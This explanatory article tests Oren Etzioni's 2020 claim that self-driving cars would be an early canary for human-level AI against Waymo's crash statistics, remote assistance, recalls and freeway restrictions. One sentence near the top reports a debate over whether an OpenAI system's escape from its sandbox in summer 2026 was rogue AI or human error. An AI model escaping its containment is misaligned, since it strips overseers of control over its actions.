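# Oren Etzioni's self-driving-car canary and Waymo's robotaxis

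## What Etzioni said self-driving cars would show

In February 2020 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni named four achievements that he said would be early signs that human-level AI was on its way. Human-level AI, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), means AI that matches people across the full range of intellectual tasks. He called the achievements canaries, after the birds miners once used to detect poisonous gas, and a canary "collapses" when the achievement occurs. One was the self-driving car. Waymo now carries paying passengers in many US cities in robotaxis, cars for hire with no human driver inside. Whether this canary has collapsed depends on what Etzioni meant. The answer matters because he used the canaries to argue that human-level AI was far off and that people would have plenty of warning before it came.

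In 2020 Etzioni was chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), a research institute in Seattle, and a professor at the University of Washington. According to his AI2 biography, *Oren Etzioni*, he helped pioneer online comparison shopping and machine reading and founded several companies, including Farecast, which Microsoft bought. He has long disputed that AI threatens human survival. AI agents are "power tools, but still tools", he said in GeekWire's *Agents, OpenAI, deepfakes, and the messy reality of the AI boom* (2026). In October 2026 he wrote up a debate with Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who takes the opposite view, in *Etzioni on AI* (Etzioni, 2026). They agreed that corporate self-regulation will not work but disagreed about whether an OpenAI system's escape from its sandbox that summer was rogue AI or human error.

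### The essay and its four canaries

The canaries come from an essay in *MIT Technology Review*, "How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization". Englander (2020), in *New article from Oren Etzioni*, summarised it for the Effective Altruism Forum on 25 February, the week it appeared. A critic on the forum LessWrong reproduced the whole text, with objections between the paragraphs, in a post titled *Response to Oren Etzioni's "How to know..."*

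Etzioni begins with the fear that superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people across the whole range of intellectual tasks, could arrive overnight. He mentions two books that treat it as a danger to humanity, Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Tegmark's *Life 3.0*. One can speculate about this endlessly, he writes, and he would sooner ask what people would observe if superintelligence were close. His canaries are:

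- machines that formulate their own learning problems, a job that human engineers did for them in 2020;
- self-driving cars;
- AI doctors, able to interview patients, consider complications and consult other doctors as well as read scans;
- a program such as Amazon's Alexa holding a substantive dialogue on a rich topic.

Etzioni leaves AI's better-known victories at Go, poker and video games off his list of canaries because he thinks most of the intelligence in them was human. People at DeepMind framed the problem of Go and designed the solution, and their program AlphaGo "merely ran the algorithm". He argues that this is also why researchers needed years of work to carry a success from one narrow task to the next. Even the scope of AlphaZero, which taught itself world-class Go in hours, had not broadened substantially since 2017.

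He rejects the Turing test for a different reason. A machine passes the test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, if a person conversing with it cannot tell it from a human. Etzioni accepts that passing would be a sign of human-level AI, but it would come too late for a warning because such AI would already exist. A useful canary therefore has to come early enough to warn people, and it has to reflect a new capability in the machine more than the skill of the team that built it.

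### The driving passage

In five sentences on self-driving cars, Etzioni says they are further off than boosters such as Elon Musk had expected and explains why driving is hard. AI can fail catastrophically in atypical situations, such as when a person in a wheelchair crosses the street. Driving also requires life-critical decisions in real time, in an unpredictable physical world and among other drivers and pedestrians. Etzioni writes that we should "deploy limited self-driving cars once they reduce accident rates", but that the canary has keeled over "only when human-level driving is achieved".

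That sentence contains two thresholds, separated by "but". A limited car that lowers the accident rate deserves its place on the road, but that alone does not make the canary collapse. A company could run a safe driverless service in a few cities for years, with Etzioni's approval, without the canary collapsing.

Etzioni's canary would collapse when cars reach human-level driving, which he never defines. He gives no crash rate, doesn't list the roads or weather a car must handle, and doesn't say what help from people is allowed. He also doesn't say whether the standard is an attentive driver or the average of all drivers, including drunk and drowsy ones.

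Engineers had terms for some of this. SAE International, an engineering association, first issued its levels of driving automation in January 2014, and the current edition is *J3016* (2021). The levels run from Level 0, where a person does all the driving, to Level 5.

At Level 4 the system does all the driving, and if something fails it brings the car to a stable stop without relying on anyone on board. It does this only within its operating domain, which is the places, roads, weather and hours it was designed for. A Level 5 car can go anywhere in its region of the world, at any hour and in all road conditions that a "typically skilled human driver" could reasonably manage. SAE International allows a Level 5 car to pull over and wait, as a person would, in white-out snowstorms, on flooded roads or on glare ice. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, defines Level 5 more simply for the public,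 as driving "under all conditions and on all roadways".

The label "Level 4" means little without a stated operating domain. SAE International points out that airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have been Level 4 for decades, and Etzioni almost certainly did not mean those.

### Three readings of "human-level driving"

The simplest interpretation, the crash-rate reading, fits Etzioni's sentence poorly. On this reading, the canary falls when self-driving cars crash no more often than human drivers do on the same kinds of road. Anyone with enough mileage and crash data can check that, which suits Etzioni's aim of an empirical test. But if fewer accidents were enough, he would have named almost the same condition twice and called it insufficient the first time.

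Etzioni's position might be defensible if "limited" describes cars in which a person still shares the driving. He discussed such cars later that year in Stanford HAI's *Is GPT-3 Intelligent?* (2020), an interview with John Etchemendy, co-director of Stanford's institute for human-centered AI. He contrasted "full blown autonomous vehicles" with the "different degrees of autonomy" in the Teslas of the day. On this reading, a driver-assistance system that prevents some crashes should be deployed, while a car that drives alone as safely as people do counts as the canary's collapse.

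If "limited" instead means confined to certain places, roads or weather, the canary falls when cars can drive wherever and whenever an ordinary licensed driver could, which is close to Level 5. This reading fits Etzioni's complaint in the essay that AI systems are "idiots savants", good at narrow tasks but less versatile than humans. Englander seems to have understood him this way, summarizing the canary as "fully self-driving cars", although Etzioni's paragraph doesn't include the word "fully".

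One difficulty is that the limits of a robotaxi service may not reflect what its cars can do. SAE International notes that a company may restrict the operating domain for business reasons, such as revenue or managing risk. A city may lack robotaxis because the cars cannot cope there or because nobody expects a profit.

The wheelchair example suggests a different standard. A car with a good crash record and a wide range might still fail in a situation its makers did not foresee. On the independence reading, the canary falls when cars handle unfamiliar situations as well as a person does, without human help. Etzioni's treatment of Go supports this reading, because if hidden human work disqualified AlphaGo, it should count against a car too.

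For robotaxis, this human work includes remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere sends advice or instructions to a driverless car that cannot determine how to proceed. In one example from SAE International, a car cannot get around unannounced roadworks, so a remote worker draws it a new path. In another, a car stops for an object in its lane, and the worker looks through its cameras, sees an empty bag and tells the car to drive on.

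The automation levels do not settle whether such a car is human-level. Under SAE International's definitions, the car is still doing all the driving while it takes advice, and both Level 4 and Level 5 allow remote assistants. A car could fully satisfy the range reading and fail the independence reading. But the standard discourages the word "autonomous" for driving automation, partly because it obscures this kind of dependence. Under the standard, a system that needs outside parties for important functions is "cooperative rather than autonomous".

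The independence reading should require only that the car cope with the strange scene in front of it, not that it direct its own learning. Etzioni covers self-directed learning in his first canary, the formulation of learning problems, which he illustrates with a teenager who wants to drive, signs up for lessons, notices that parallel parking is going badly and practises it. If human-level driving, his second canary, also included that kind of learning, it could never fall before the first, and he would have had little need for both.

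Etzioni's wording fits the range and independence readings better than the crash-rate reading, but it doesn't settle which of those two he meant. "Limited" suggests range, while his account of why driving is hard is mostly about surprises and other people.

### How the list changed

Etzioni did not name self-driving cars as a canary in Xconomy's *Etzioni on A.I. Hype, Reality, Lifesaving Potential, and More* (2017). Asked which tasks would suggest that general AI was getting closer, he first named language understanding, because five minutes with Siri or Alexa showed how little they understood. He added standardized tests, which his institute was already giving to its programs Aristo and Euclid to compare them with average fourth and eighth graders.

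In that conversation, Etzioni described driving and medicine as the great benefits of AI. He cited a million highway accidents and more than 30,000 deaths, and said many could be prevented over the next 10 to 20 years. Self-driving cars were also his example of an AI application that a regulator should check for safety. By 2020, driving and medicine had each become a canary, language was still on his list as the fourth item, and standardized tests were no longer on it. The driving passage may have two thresholds because Etzioni valued self-driving cars as a way to save lives before he treated them as evidence about AI.

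In a Stanford interview in October 2020, Etzioni discussed the safety case for self-driving cars separately from their role as a canary. He told Etchemendy that if any technology can reduce the 40,000 deaths a year on US highways, rolling it out is "a moral imperative". Etchemendy worried that a car might be far safer statistically and still kill someone in a crash that an attentive human would have avoided, and that juries would punish the company for it. Etzioni shared the worry and hoped that a gradual rollout would give people time to adjust. He said that the canaries "haven't yet fallen" and that fully autonomous vehicles were "further away than we think". On a later panel, Technology Policy Institute's *AI Separating Hype from Reality*, he still referred to the time "when eventually we'll have self-driving cars".

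### The timeline argument

Etzioni did not set out his case in numbered steps, but it comes to four premises:

1. Human-level AI is decades away. In 2020 he put even the versatility of a five-year-old child at that distance.
2. Canaries will fall before human-level AI arrives.
3. When a canary falls, people will still have "ample time" to design off-switches and to settle which red lines AI must not cross.
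4. Until then, worry about superintelligence is a distraction from present problems, such as AI's effect on jobs and discrimination in criminal sentencing or credit scoring.

The canaries are the alarm in the second and third premises, and until they collapse, they are also evidence for the first. Etzioni told Etchemendy that if the warning signals do not occur, the danger remains hypothetical, "decades, maybe even centuries out". If the driving canary collapsed, the case for a distant date would be weaker and the period of preparation would begin. Etzioni does not say how long "ample time" is. He is also unclear about how many canaries must collapse, since he promises ample time after "a canary" collapses but dismisses the worry "until the canaries start dying".

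Etzioni also responds to the argument that people should prepare for a catastrophe even if it is very unlikely. He compares it to Pascal's wager, the 17th-century argument that one should act as if God exists because the penalty for being wrong is infinite. He points out that an equally improbable god might punish every Christian act with everlasting hell, so infinite penalties can justify contradictory conduct. The LessWrong critic answered that the chance of human-level AI arriving soon is small only in the way that the chance of a car crash is small, and that people wear seatbelts despite those odds.

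Four years earlier, Etzioni had gathered evidence that superintelligence was far off. In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent an anonymous one-question survey on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, researchers it honours for sustained contributions to the field. The survey asked when "we will achieve Superintelligence", in Bostrom's sense. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019) gives the results. Of the 80 who replied, none chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% more than 25 years and 25% never. Etzioni treated 25 years as beyond the foreseeable horizon and concluded that few experts saw a threat. Dafoe and Russell (2016), in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, objected that he had not asked about a threat. Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had answered "more than 25 years"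 and was still worried. Bostrom had asked leading researchers about harm, and over half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out badly or catastrophically for humanity. Dafoe and Russell added that, by Etzioni's logic, people should ignore climate change as well. Etzioni replied that his survey had contributed data, which was what the debate needed. The data show that most respondents did not expect superintelligence within 25 years. They don't settle whether anyone should have been preparing for it.

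## The case that the canary has fallen

When Etzioni published his canaries in February 2020, driverless cars were barely past testing. By the end of that September, Waymo's driverless cars had covered 65,000 miles, all in the Phoenix area, according to *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020). By June 2026 they had covered 271.3 million miles in five metropolitan areas, with far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same places. That record is the best evidence that self-driving cars have reached human level.

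### From Phoenix to 14 cities

Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project. It opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, and started on a small scale in Austin in 2024. Those dates come from *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), in which the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, summarises its own study. Atlanta, Miami, Nashville, Orlando, Dallas, Houston and San Antonio followed. At the start of September 2026 Waymo added Denver, San Diego and Tampa, for a total of 14 cities, according to Compton's *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026). Waymo let people in gradually at first, but since 14 October anyone in San Antonio, San Diego or Tampa has been able to download the app and hail a car, according to its *From the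 road* (2026).

Waymo's freeway trips came later than its city ones. In October 2025 Waymo was still testing freeway driving and had not extended it to all its cars, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*. By spring 2026 its passenger service included freeways. Waymo then halted freeway driving for more than two months and resumed it at the end of July 2026.

The best ride counts come from California's utilities regulator. In *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, Hubbard (2026) puts the state total for September 2026 at 1,528,823 driverless rides, or about 357,000 a week, up 50% from September 2025. Over the whole quarter, Waymo's cars gave 4.08 million rides in California and drove 33.3 million miles.

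National figures are less certain. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) cites Bloomberg's breakdown of the fleet, which adds up to at least 3,800 cars. More than 1,200 of them cover over 330 square miles around San Francisco, while Tampa has a few dozen cars in 50 square miles. Herger's rough estimate of 4 million rides a month is probably too high, because it starts from 1.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area alone, about what the regulator counted for all of California. If cars elsewhere are as busy as California's, extrapolating from the September figures gives a little under 3 million rides a month nationwide.

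Other companies have driverless cars on the road, though their US operations are much smaller. Understanding AI lists Zoox in Las Vegas, Tesla in Austin and May Mobility in several small cities, and some of these companies' cars still run with a safety driver. In China, Baidu's Apollo Go announced in February 2026 that it had passed 118 million driverless miles. Waymo reached 200 million the same month, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a paper on insuring driverless cars. But the Chinese government publishes no crash data, and Tesla redacts most of the important details from its US crash reports, so the safety case rests almost entirely on Waymo.

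### How to compare a robotaxi with human drivers

Waymo publishes a running comparison of its crash rate with that of human drivers. Each rate is the number of vehicles in that group that crashed, divided by the total miles that group drove. The calculation is simple, but it is hard to make sure both rates measure the same thing.

Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash per 200 miles driven, but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. A robotaxi company reports every crash that one of its cars is in, so the rate for human drivers has to count crashed vehicles too. Published road statistics often count crashes instead. Since the average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, a researcher who used those statistics would make robotaxis look almost twice as dangerous, compared with human drivers, as they are.

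The definition of a crash matters even more. Robotaxi companies have had to report very minor contact to NHTSA, and 41% of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles or objects changed each vehicle's velocity by less than 1 mph. Human drivers rarely report such bumps, and NHTSA estimates that they also fail to report 32% of crashes that injure someone. Waymo therefore concentrates on injuries, serious injuries and airbag deployments, which appear reasonably reliably in both sets of records.

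The human benchmark comes from state records of police-reported crashes and of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo's researchers count only passenger vehicles on surface streets. They raise the human injury rate to allow for unreported crashes, but make no such correction for serious injuries or airbags. They then weight the human rate by where the robotaxis drive, so the benchmark is higher for driving in a dense district with many crashes than in a quiet suburb. The human rate differs greatly by location, with 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. The method cannot adjust for time of day, because the mileage data are annual averages.

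### What the comparisons found

Waymo's figures to June 2026 imply the following totals for its 271.3 million miles.

| Outcome of the crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |

The ranges show how much chance could have changed the result, assuming that Waymo's crashes follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of random events, and that the human benchmark is exact. Errors in the benchmark would add to the uncertainty. The count of serious crashes could also rise, because Waymo uses police reports to classify them and marks a case as "unknown" until it obtains the report.

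Waymo's advantage is greatest in some of the situations that people find hardest. At intersections, its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, while human drivers would have had about 404. They had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians, compared with an expected 93, and 9 with cyclists, compared with an expected 65. These results are directly relevant because Etzioni stressed pedestrians and the unpredictability of other people when he explained why driving is difficult.

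The advantage is smaller in front-to-rear crashes, with 88 against 169. Most of the remaining crashes seem to be other drivers running into Waymos. Understanding AI reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and in 48 of them another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind. The review relied on Waymo's accounts, but federal data on which part of each car made contact suggest the same pattern. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used those data to study the more severe rear-end crashes of driverless cars from several companies, and found that the driverless car hit the other vehicle only about once for every eight times it was hit.

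Waymo's researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed journals. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covers the first 7.14 million driverless miles, to October 2023. It reports 0.41 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 2.80 for human drivers. The current figures are 0.67 and 3.77, a similar ratio over nearly 40 times the distance. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by the same group, divides crashes over 56.7 million miles into 11 types and again reports the largest reduction at intersections.

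Insurance records don't depend on whether anyone called the police. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared liability claims, in which other people seek compensation for damage or injury, for Waymo's cars and human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* gives the results for 25.3 million miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin, where Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers. Liability claims also come closer to measuring fault than crash counts do, since a driver who is hit from behind at a red light seldom has to pay.

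### Disputes over the evidence

Waymo employees did much of this research, and the company benefits from good results. But it must report crashes by law, and it publishes the report number of each one it counts, so outsiders can check its counts against federal files. The IIHS study is more reassuring because Waymo did not conduct it. Its researchers took the federal reports for 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates and incidents that were not really crashes, and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars were in 64 such crashes, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. Their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, very close to Waymo's own figure.

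IIHS still had to take the mileage from Waymo, which discloses it voluntarily. No other company does, and IIHS could not calculate a crash rate for any of the others. IIHS president David Harkey concluded that driverless cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" but that the federal data are not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

The size of Waymo's advantage in any one city depends heavily on which crashes researchers count. IIHS found a crash rate 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, while Waymo finds 71% fewer injury crashes in Phoenix and 90% fewer in San Francisco. IIHS included many crashes that hurt nobody, which may account for some of the difference. In Austin, IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, based on a small sample. Waymo's later data, from 21 million miles there, show 84% fewer injury crashes.

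A more basic complaint is that the average human driver is easy to beat. The average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone, and many of them drive old cars. To account for the age of the cars, Swiss Re also compared Waymo with recent models, which have better safety equipment. The reductions were nearly the same, at 86% for property damage and 90% for injuries. Nobody has been able to make the same comparison with sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive. But to match Waymo, they would need an injury-crash rate less than a fifth of the general average.

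Professional drivers are another possible benchmark. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, compared robotaxis in San Francisco with Uber's human drivers. Waymo had 14.1 crashes per million miles, nearly the same as the Uber drivers' 15.5. But Waymo had then reported only about a million driverless miles under its pilot permit, and the comparison counted minor bumps and serious crashes alike. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that was then Waymo's main rival, had 58.6 crashes per million miles in its pilot service. Waymo's record therefore can't be assumed to apply to other companies' driverless cars, which may be much worse.

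The correction for unreported human crashes also favours Waymo, but the result doesn't depend on it. Without the correction, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's reduction would fall from 82% to about 74%. The serious-injury and airbag figures use no correction, even though people probably fail to report some of those crashes too.

Robotaxis are also often empty, which leaves fewer people to injure however well the cars drive. In the third quarter of 2026, nearly half of Waymo's miles in California had no rider on board. Jang found that 52% of driverless cars in crashes were unoccupied. Someone was hurt in 28% of the more severe driverless crashes, compared with 66% of human ones, and empty cars accounted for about 42% of that gap. Having nobody inside makes a crash less likely to cause an injury but doesn't change how often cars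 crash. Waymo points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes with an airbag deployment are down by the same 82% as injury crashes. Empty cars therefore explain some of the fall in injuries but cannot explain most of Waymo's advantage.

### Deaths

Fatal crashes are too rare for a firm comparison. NHTSA (2026) estimates that US roads had 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2025. At that rate, the number of deaths to expect over Waymo's mileage is:

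271.3 million miles × 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles ≈ 3 deaths

The choice of year changes the result little. The 2024 rate of 1.19 gives 3.2 deaths, and the early 2026 rate of 0.99 (NHTSA, *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats*, 2026) gives 2.7.

At least two people died in crashes involving driverless Waymos during this period. In January 2025, an SUV traveling at high speed hit a line of cars stopped at a red light in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and one person died, according to Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers*. Understanding AI also reports that in September 2025 a motorcyclist hit the rear of a Waymo as it entered a parking lot, fell into the path of another car and died. A third person died in Dallas in August 2026, after the period and outside the five areas in Waymo's data. A car hit him and threw him against a Waymo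 in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

Two deaths where one would expect three is no evidence of greater safety. A fleet as deadly as the national average would have two or fewer deaths over this distance about 42% of the time. Two deaths are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about a tenth of the national average to more than double it. At 900 million miles, the expected number would be about ten, and a total of two would be hard to attribute to chance.

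Even the figure of three is only a rough guide. The official rate counts each death once, however many vehicles were in the crash, while the Waymo count includes any death in a crash involving a Waymo. That difference alone would make a fair benchmark higher than three. But the national rate also covers rural roads, freeways and heavy trucks, so it is a poor match for a city taxi. Waymo says it has too few miles to publish a separate comparison for deaths. The circumstances of the two crashes are more informative than the total, since in both someone else ran into the Waymo.

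### The crash-rate reading

If human-level driving means crashing no more often than people do on the same kinds of road, Waymo's cars have reached it on city streets. In five metropolitan areas, they have had crashes involving injuries, serious injuries or airbag deployments far less often than the average driver. Waymo has driven too few freeway miles for a comparison there, and none of the five areas gets much snow. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) add that the cars have driven only on urban roads that Waymo mapped beforehand.

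Waymo also argues that its crash rate could not be so low if its cars handled rare hazards badly. Its fleet drives millions of miles a week, so it often encounters hazards that one driver meets only occasionally, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car or a driver running a red light. The low crash rate is good evidence of how the cars handle these hazards. It is weaker evidence of how they handle situations that are new to the whole fleet, since a car can avoid a crash by stopping and waiting for a person to help.

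## The case that the canary is still alive

In November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and a week later Waymo suspended its Bay Area service because of flooding. Neither event changes the cars' low crash rate on city streets. But any licensed driver may use a freeway, and most people get past confusing roadworks without calling for help. If Etzioni meant that kind of driving, Waymo's cars have not achieved it.

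### Where the cars can drive

Waymo was carrying passengers in 15 metropolitan areas in mid-November, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. In each area, the cars stay within a mapped service area. Nobody can take a Waymo from Dallas to Houston, or along the country roads between them.

Waymo had offered passengers freeway trips in only five of those areas: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. It has now stopped them in all five. On 5 November three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another Waymo tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) restricted Waymo's permit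 on 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Waymo also stopped freeway trips in the other states, where the DMV has no authority. It is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. The DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably handle construction zones and emergency vehicles, and has set no date for a decision.

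Flooding also limits the service. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo detected water on a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit and slowed down, but kept going. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. As an interim remedy, it shrank the operating domain, using weather controls and map changes to keep the cars off faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026).

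Seven months later, robotaxis still got stuck in San Francisco during a storm on 18 November, causing traffic jams when they could not get through flooded streets, according to Campbell (2026) in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*. Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet in advance, and it paused service at around 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*.

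Waymo's passenger service has little experience of snow and has yet to go through a full winter in Denver.

These limits keep the service at Level 4, because a Level 5 car would at least have to be able to drive on a freeway in good weather. So the canary is still alive on the range reading.

A defender of the cars could reply that people avoid some conditions too. Plenty of licensed drivers stay off freeways or stay home when it snows, and SAE International allows even a Level 5 car to wait out a flood. That reply is fair for flooding, where suspending a whole region's service may reflect Waymo's caution more than its cars' ability. The reply doesn't work for freeways. Some gaps in Waymo's coverage may exist because nobody expects a profit there, but Waymo was already selling freeway trips and lost its permission in California because its cars kept entering construction zones.

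The operating domain is also growing, from six cities in February 2026 to 15 metropolitan areas in November. But most of that growth has been in places much like the ones Waymo already served. The range reading requires the cars to master new kinds of road and weather, and Waymo ended the year with less freeway service than it had at the start.

### How remote assistance works

Under the independence reading, the test is whether cars can handle unfamiliar situations without human help. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use remote assistance, and Waymo described its process in a letter that Markey's office (2026) published.

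The car's software starts the process by sending a request when a situation is ambiguous and more context might help, even if the car could confidently proceed alone. The request goes to a helper from a shared pool who has the right training. Until then, no helper has been watching that car. The helper looks at the scene, typically through the car's cameras, and sends an answer. Some requests are simple, such as checking whether anyone is in the car or whether it is clean. In harder ones, the helper suggests a path around an obstacle.

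The answer takes seconds, and the car's software stays in control while it waits. Waymo wrote that the software usually resolves the question before the answer arrives. Otherwise, it can follow the advice, delay acting on it or reject it. In one of Waymo's examples, a helper suggested a route, but the car held back because it had detected a cyclist about to cross that path. Helpers are not involved in avoiding imminent collisions because their answers would come too late.

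Waymo's helpers cannot steer or brake the car. The company has built a tool that lets a specialist prompt a car stopped on a fast road to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph, but as of February nobody had used it outside training. Tesla gives its remote staff more control. As a last resort, they can drive a car themselves at up to 10 mph.

### How much the cars rely on it

Waymo had about 70 helpers on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). About half worked in the United States and half in the Philippines. That is about one helper for every 43 cars, too few for people to be secretly driving the whole fleet.

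But this ratio does not show that help is rare. Seventy people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, and Waymo's cars were driving just over 4 million miles a week:

4,000,000 miles ÷ 11,760 hours ≈ 340 miles per hour of a helper's time

If each request took 30 seconds, the helpers could answer one for roughly every three miles of driving. The true frequency may be far lower. Waymo wrote that requests per mile have fallen substantially, but it gave no figure. Senator Markey's office reported in *Remote Back Seat Operators* that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their helpers intervene.

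Markey's office argues that if helpers intervene often, the cars "still rely heavily on human intervention", even though nobody is steering them remotely. At a Senate hearing in February, Markey asked Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, whether a human helps the vehicle navigate difficult driving scenarios. According to TheBlaze, Peña answered "Yes". He had just described the guidance as "one additional input" for a car that is always in charge of the driving.

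Waymo also argues that the number of requests is not a useful measure, because the software resolves the vast majority of them without an answer. That may be true, but Waymo could instead publish the number of requests in which the answer mattered. Markey had asked for almost the same figure, the proportion of sessions in which human input altered the car's driving plan, and Waymo did not provide it.

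Waymo's distinction between advice and control matters for safety and legal responsibility. It matters less for Etzioni's test if human work counts against a car, as it did against AlphaGo. A helper who works out a path around roadworks has done the difficult part of the driving at that moment. How much this counts against Waymo depends on how often it happens, which only Waymo knows.

Human advice can also make the driving worse. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents, found that a Waymo illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from a helper. Markey's office cites the case as a reason to doubt the companies' assurances that their cars would ignore dangerous advice.

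### School buses, closed lanes and hand signals

School buses have been one of Waymo's most persistent problems. Drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after media reports that a Waymo had driven around a stopped school bus (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

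Waymo's explanation is in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software includes features that keep the car from obstructing priority vehicles, including buses. A release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025 changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. After that, when a car was stopped or stopping for a school bus, the software sometimes classified it as blocking the bus, and the car drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing.

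Waymo knew of 12 citations for this behaviour and no collisions. It had installed a fix on all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November 2025 and filed a recall in December. The Austin school district documented 19 violations. In a letter quoted by GovTech, the district wrote that in one of them the car drove past the bus "while the student was still in the road".

The fix may not have worked. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry because most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The cars did not necessarily get worse, since Waymo was also adding cars and schools were watching for violations. Opening an inquiry also does not establish that the fix failed, and Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA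 Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

Waymo's trouble with freeway construction has followed a similar course. It issued a recall in June 2026 after cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. More than a dozen such incidents had occurred by then. Waymo resumed freeway service at the end of July, and the Burlingame incident followed in November. On 19 November it filed another recall over closed freeway lanes. It was still working on the remedy and reported no collisions or injuries, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

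Waymo filed a second recall the same day, over how its cars responded to police officers directing traffic. A Waymo had followed an officer's directions at an intersection, but then something briefly blocked the officer from view, and a collision followed. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the cars did not stay stopped for police hand signals and that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles. Waymo had finished updating the software on 6 November.

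San Francisco has had other problems with robotaxis, including malfunctions during power cuts and traffic jams on 4 July 2026. The city took its concerns to Washington that month (DiFeliciantonio, 2026, *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington*). One proposal there would set federal standards to stop robotaxis from blocking emergency crews (Pho, 2026, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*). Power cuts and storms are a particularly hard test of remote assistance because they can confuse many cars at once. A pool of 70 helpers that copes easily with scattered requests might not cope with hundreds of simultaneous ones.

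### Whether people make the same mistakes

None of these recalls involves Etzioni's example, a person in a wheelchair crossing the street. Waymo's crash figures count pedestrians as a single group, so they don't show how the cars respond to wheelchair users. The overall record with pedestrians is good, but NHTSA and the NTSB are investigating a Waymo that struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026.

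Avoiding a wheelchair user may be easier than Etzioni supposed, because a car only needs to detect that something is moving into its path, not recognise it as a wheelchair. The failures behind the recalls over school buses, floods and hand signals look more like a lack of understanding than a lack of attention or perception. The cars detected what was in front of them and then responded wrongly. They stopped for a bus and then treated themselves as an obstruction to it. They detected floodwater and drove into it slowly. When they briefly lost sight of a traffic officer, they didn't assume, as a human driver would, that the officer was still there.

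People make many of the same errors, however. They pass stopped school buses, drive into floodwater and ignore road-closure signs. If people make these errors as often as Waymo's cars do, the recalls are not evidence that the cars drive worse than people, whatever the cause of each error.

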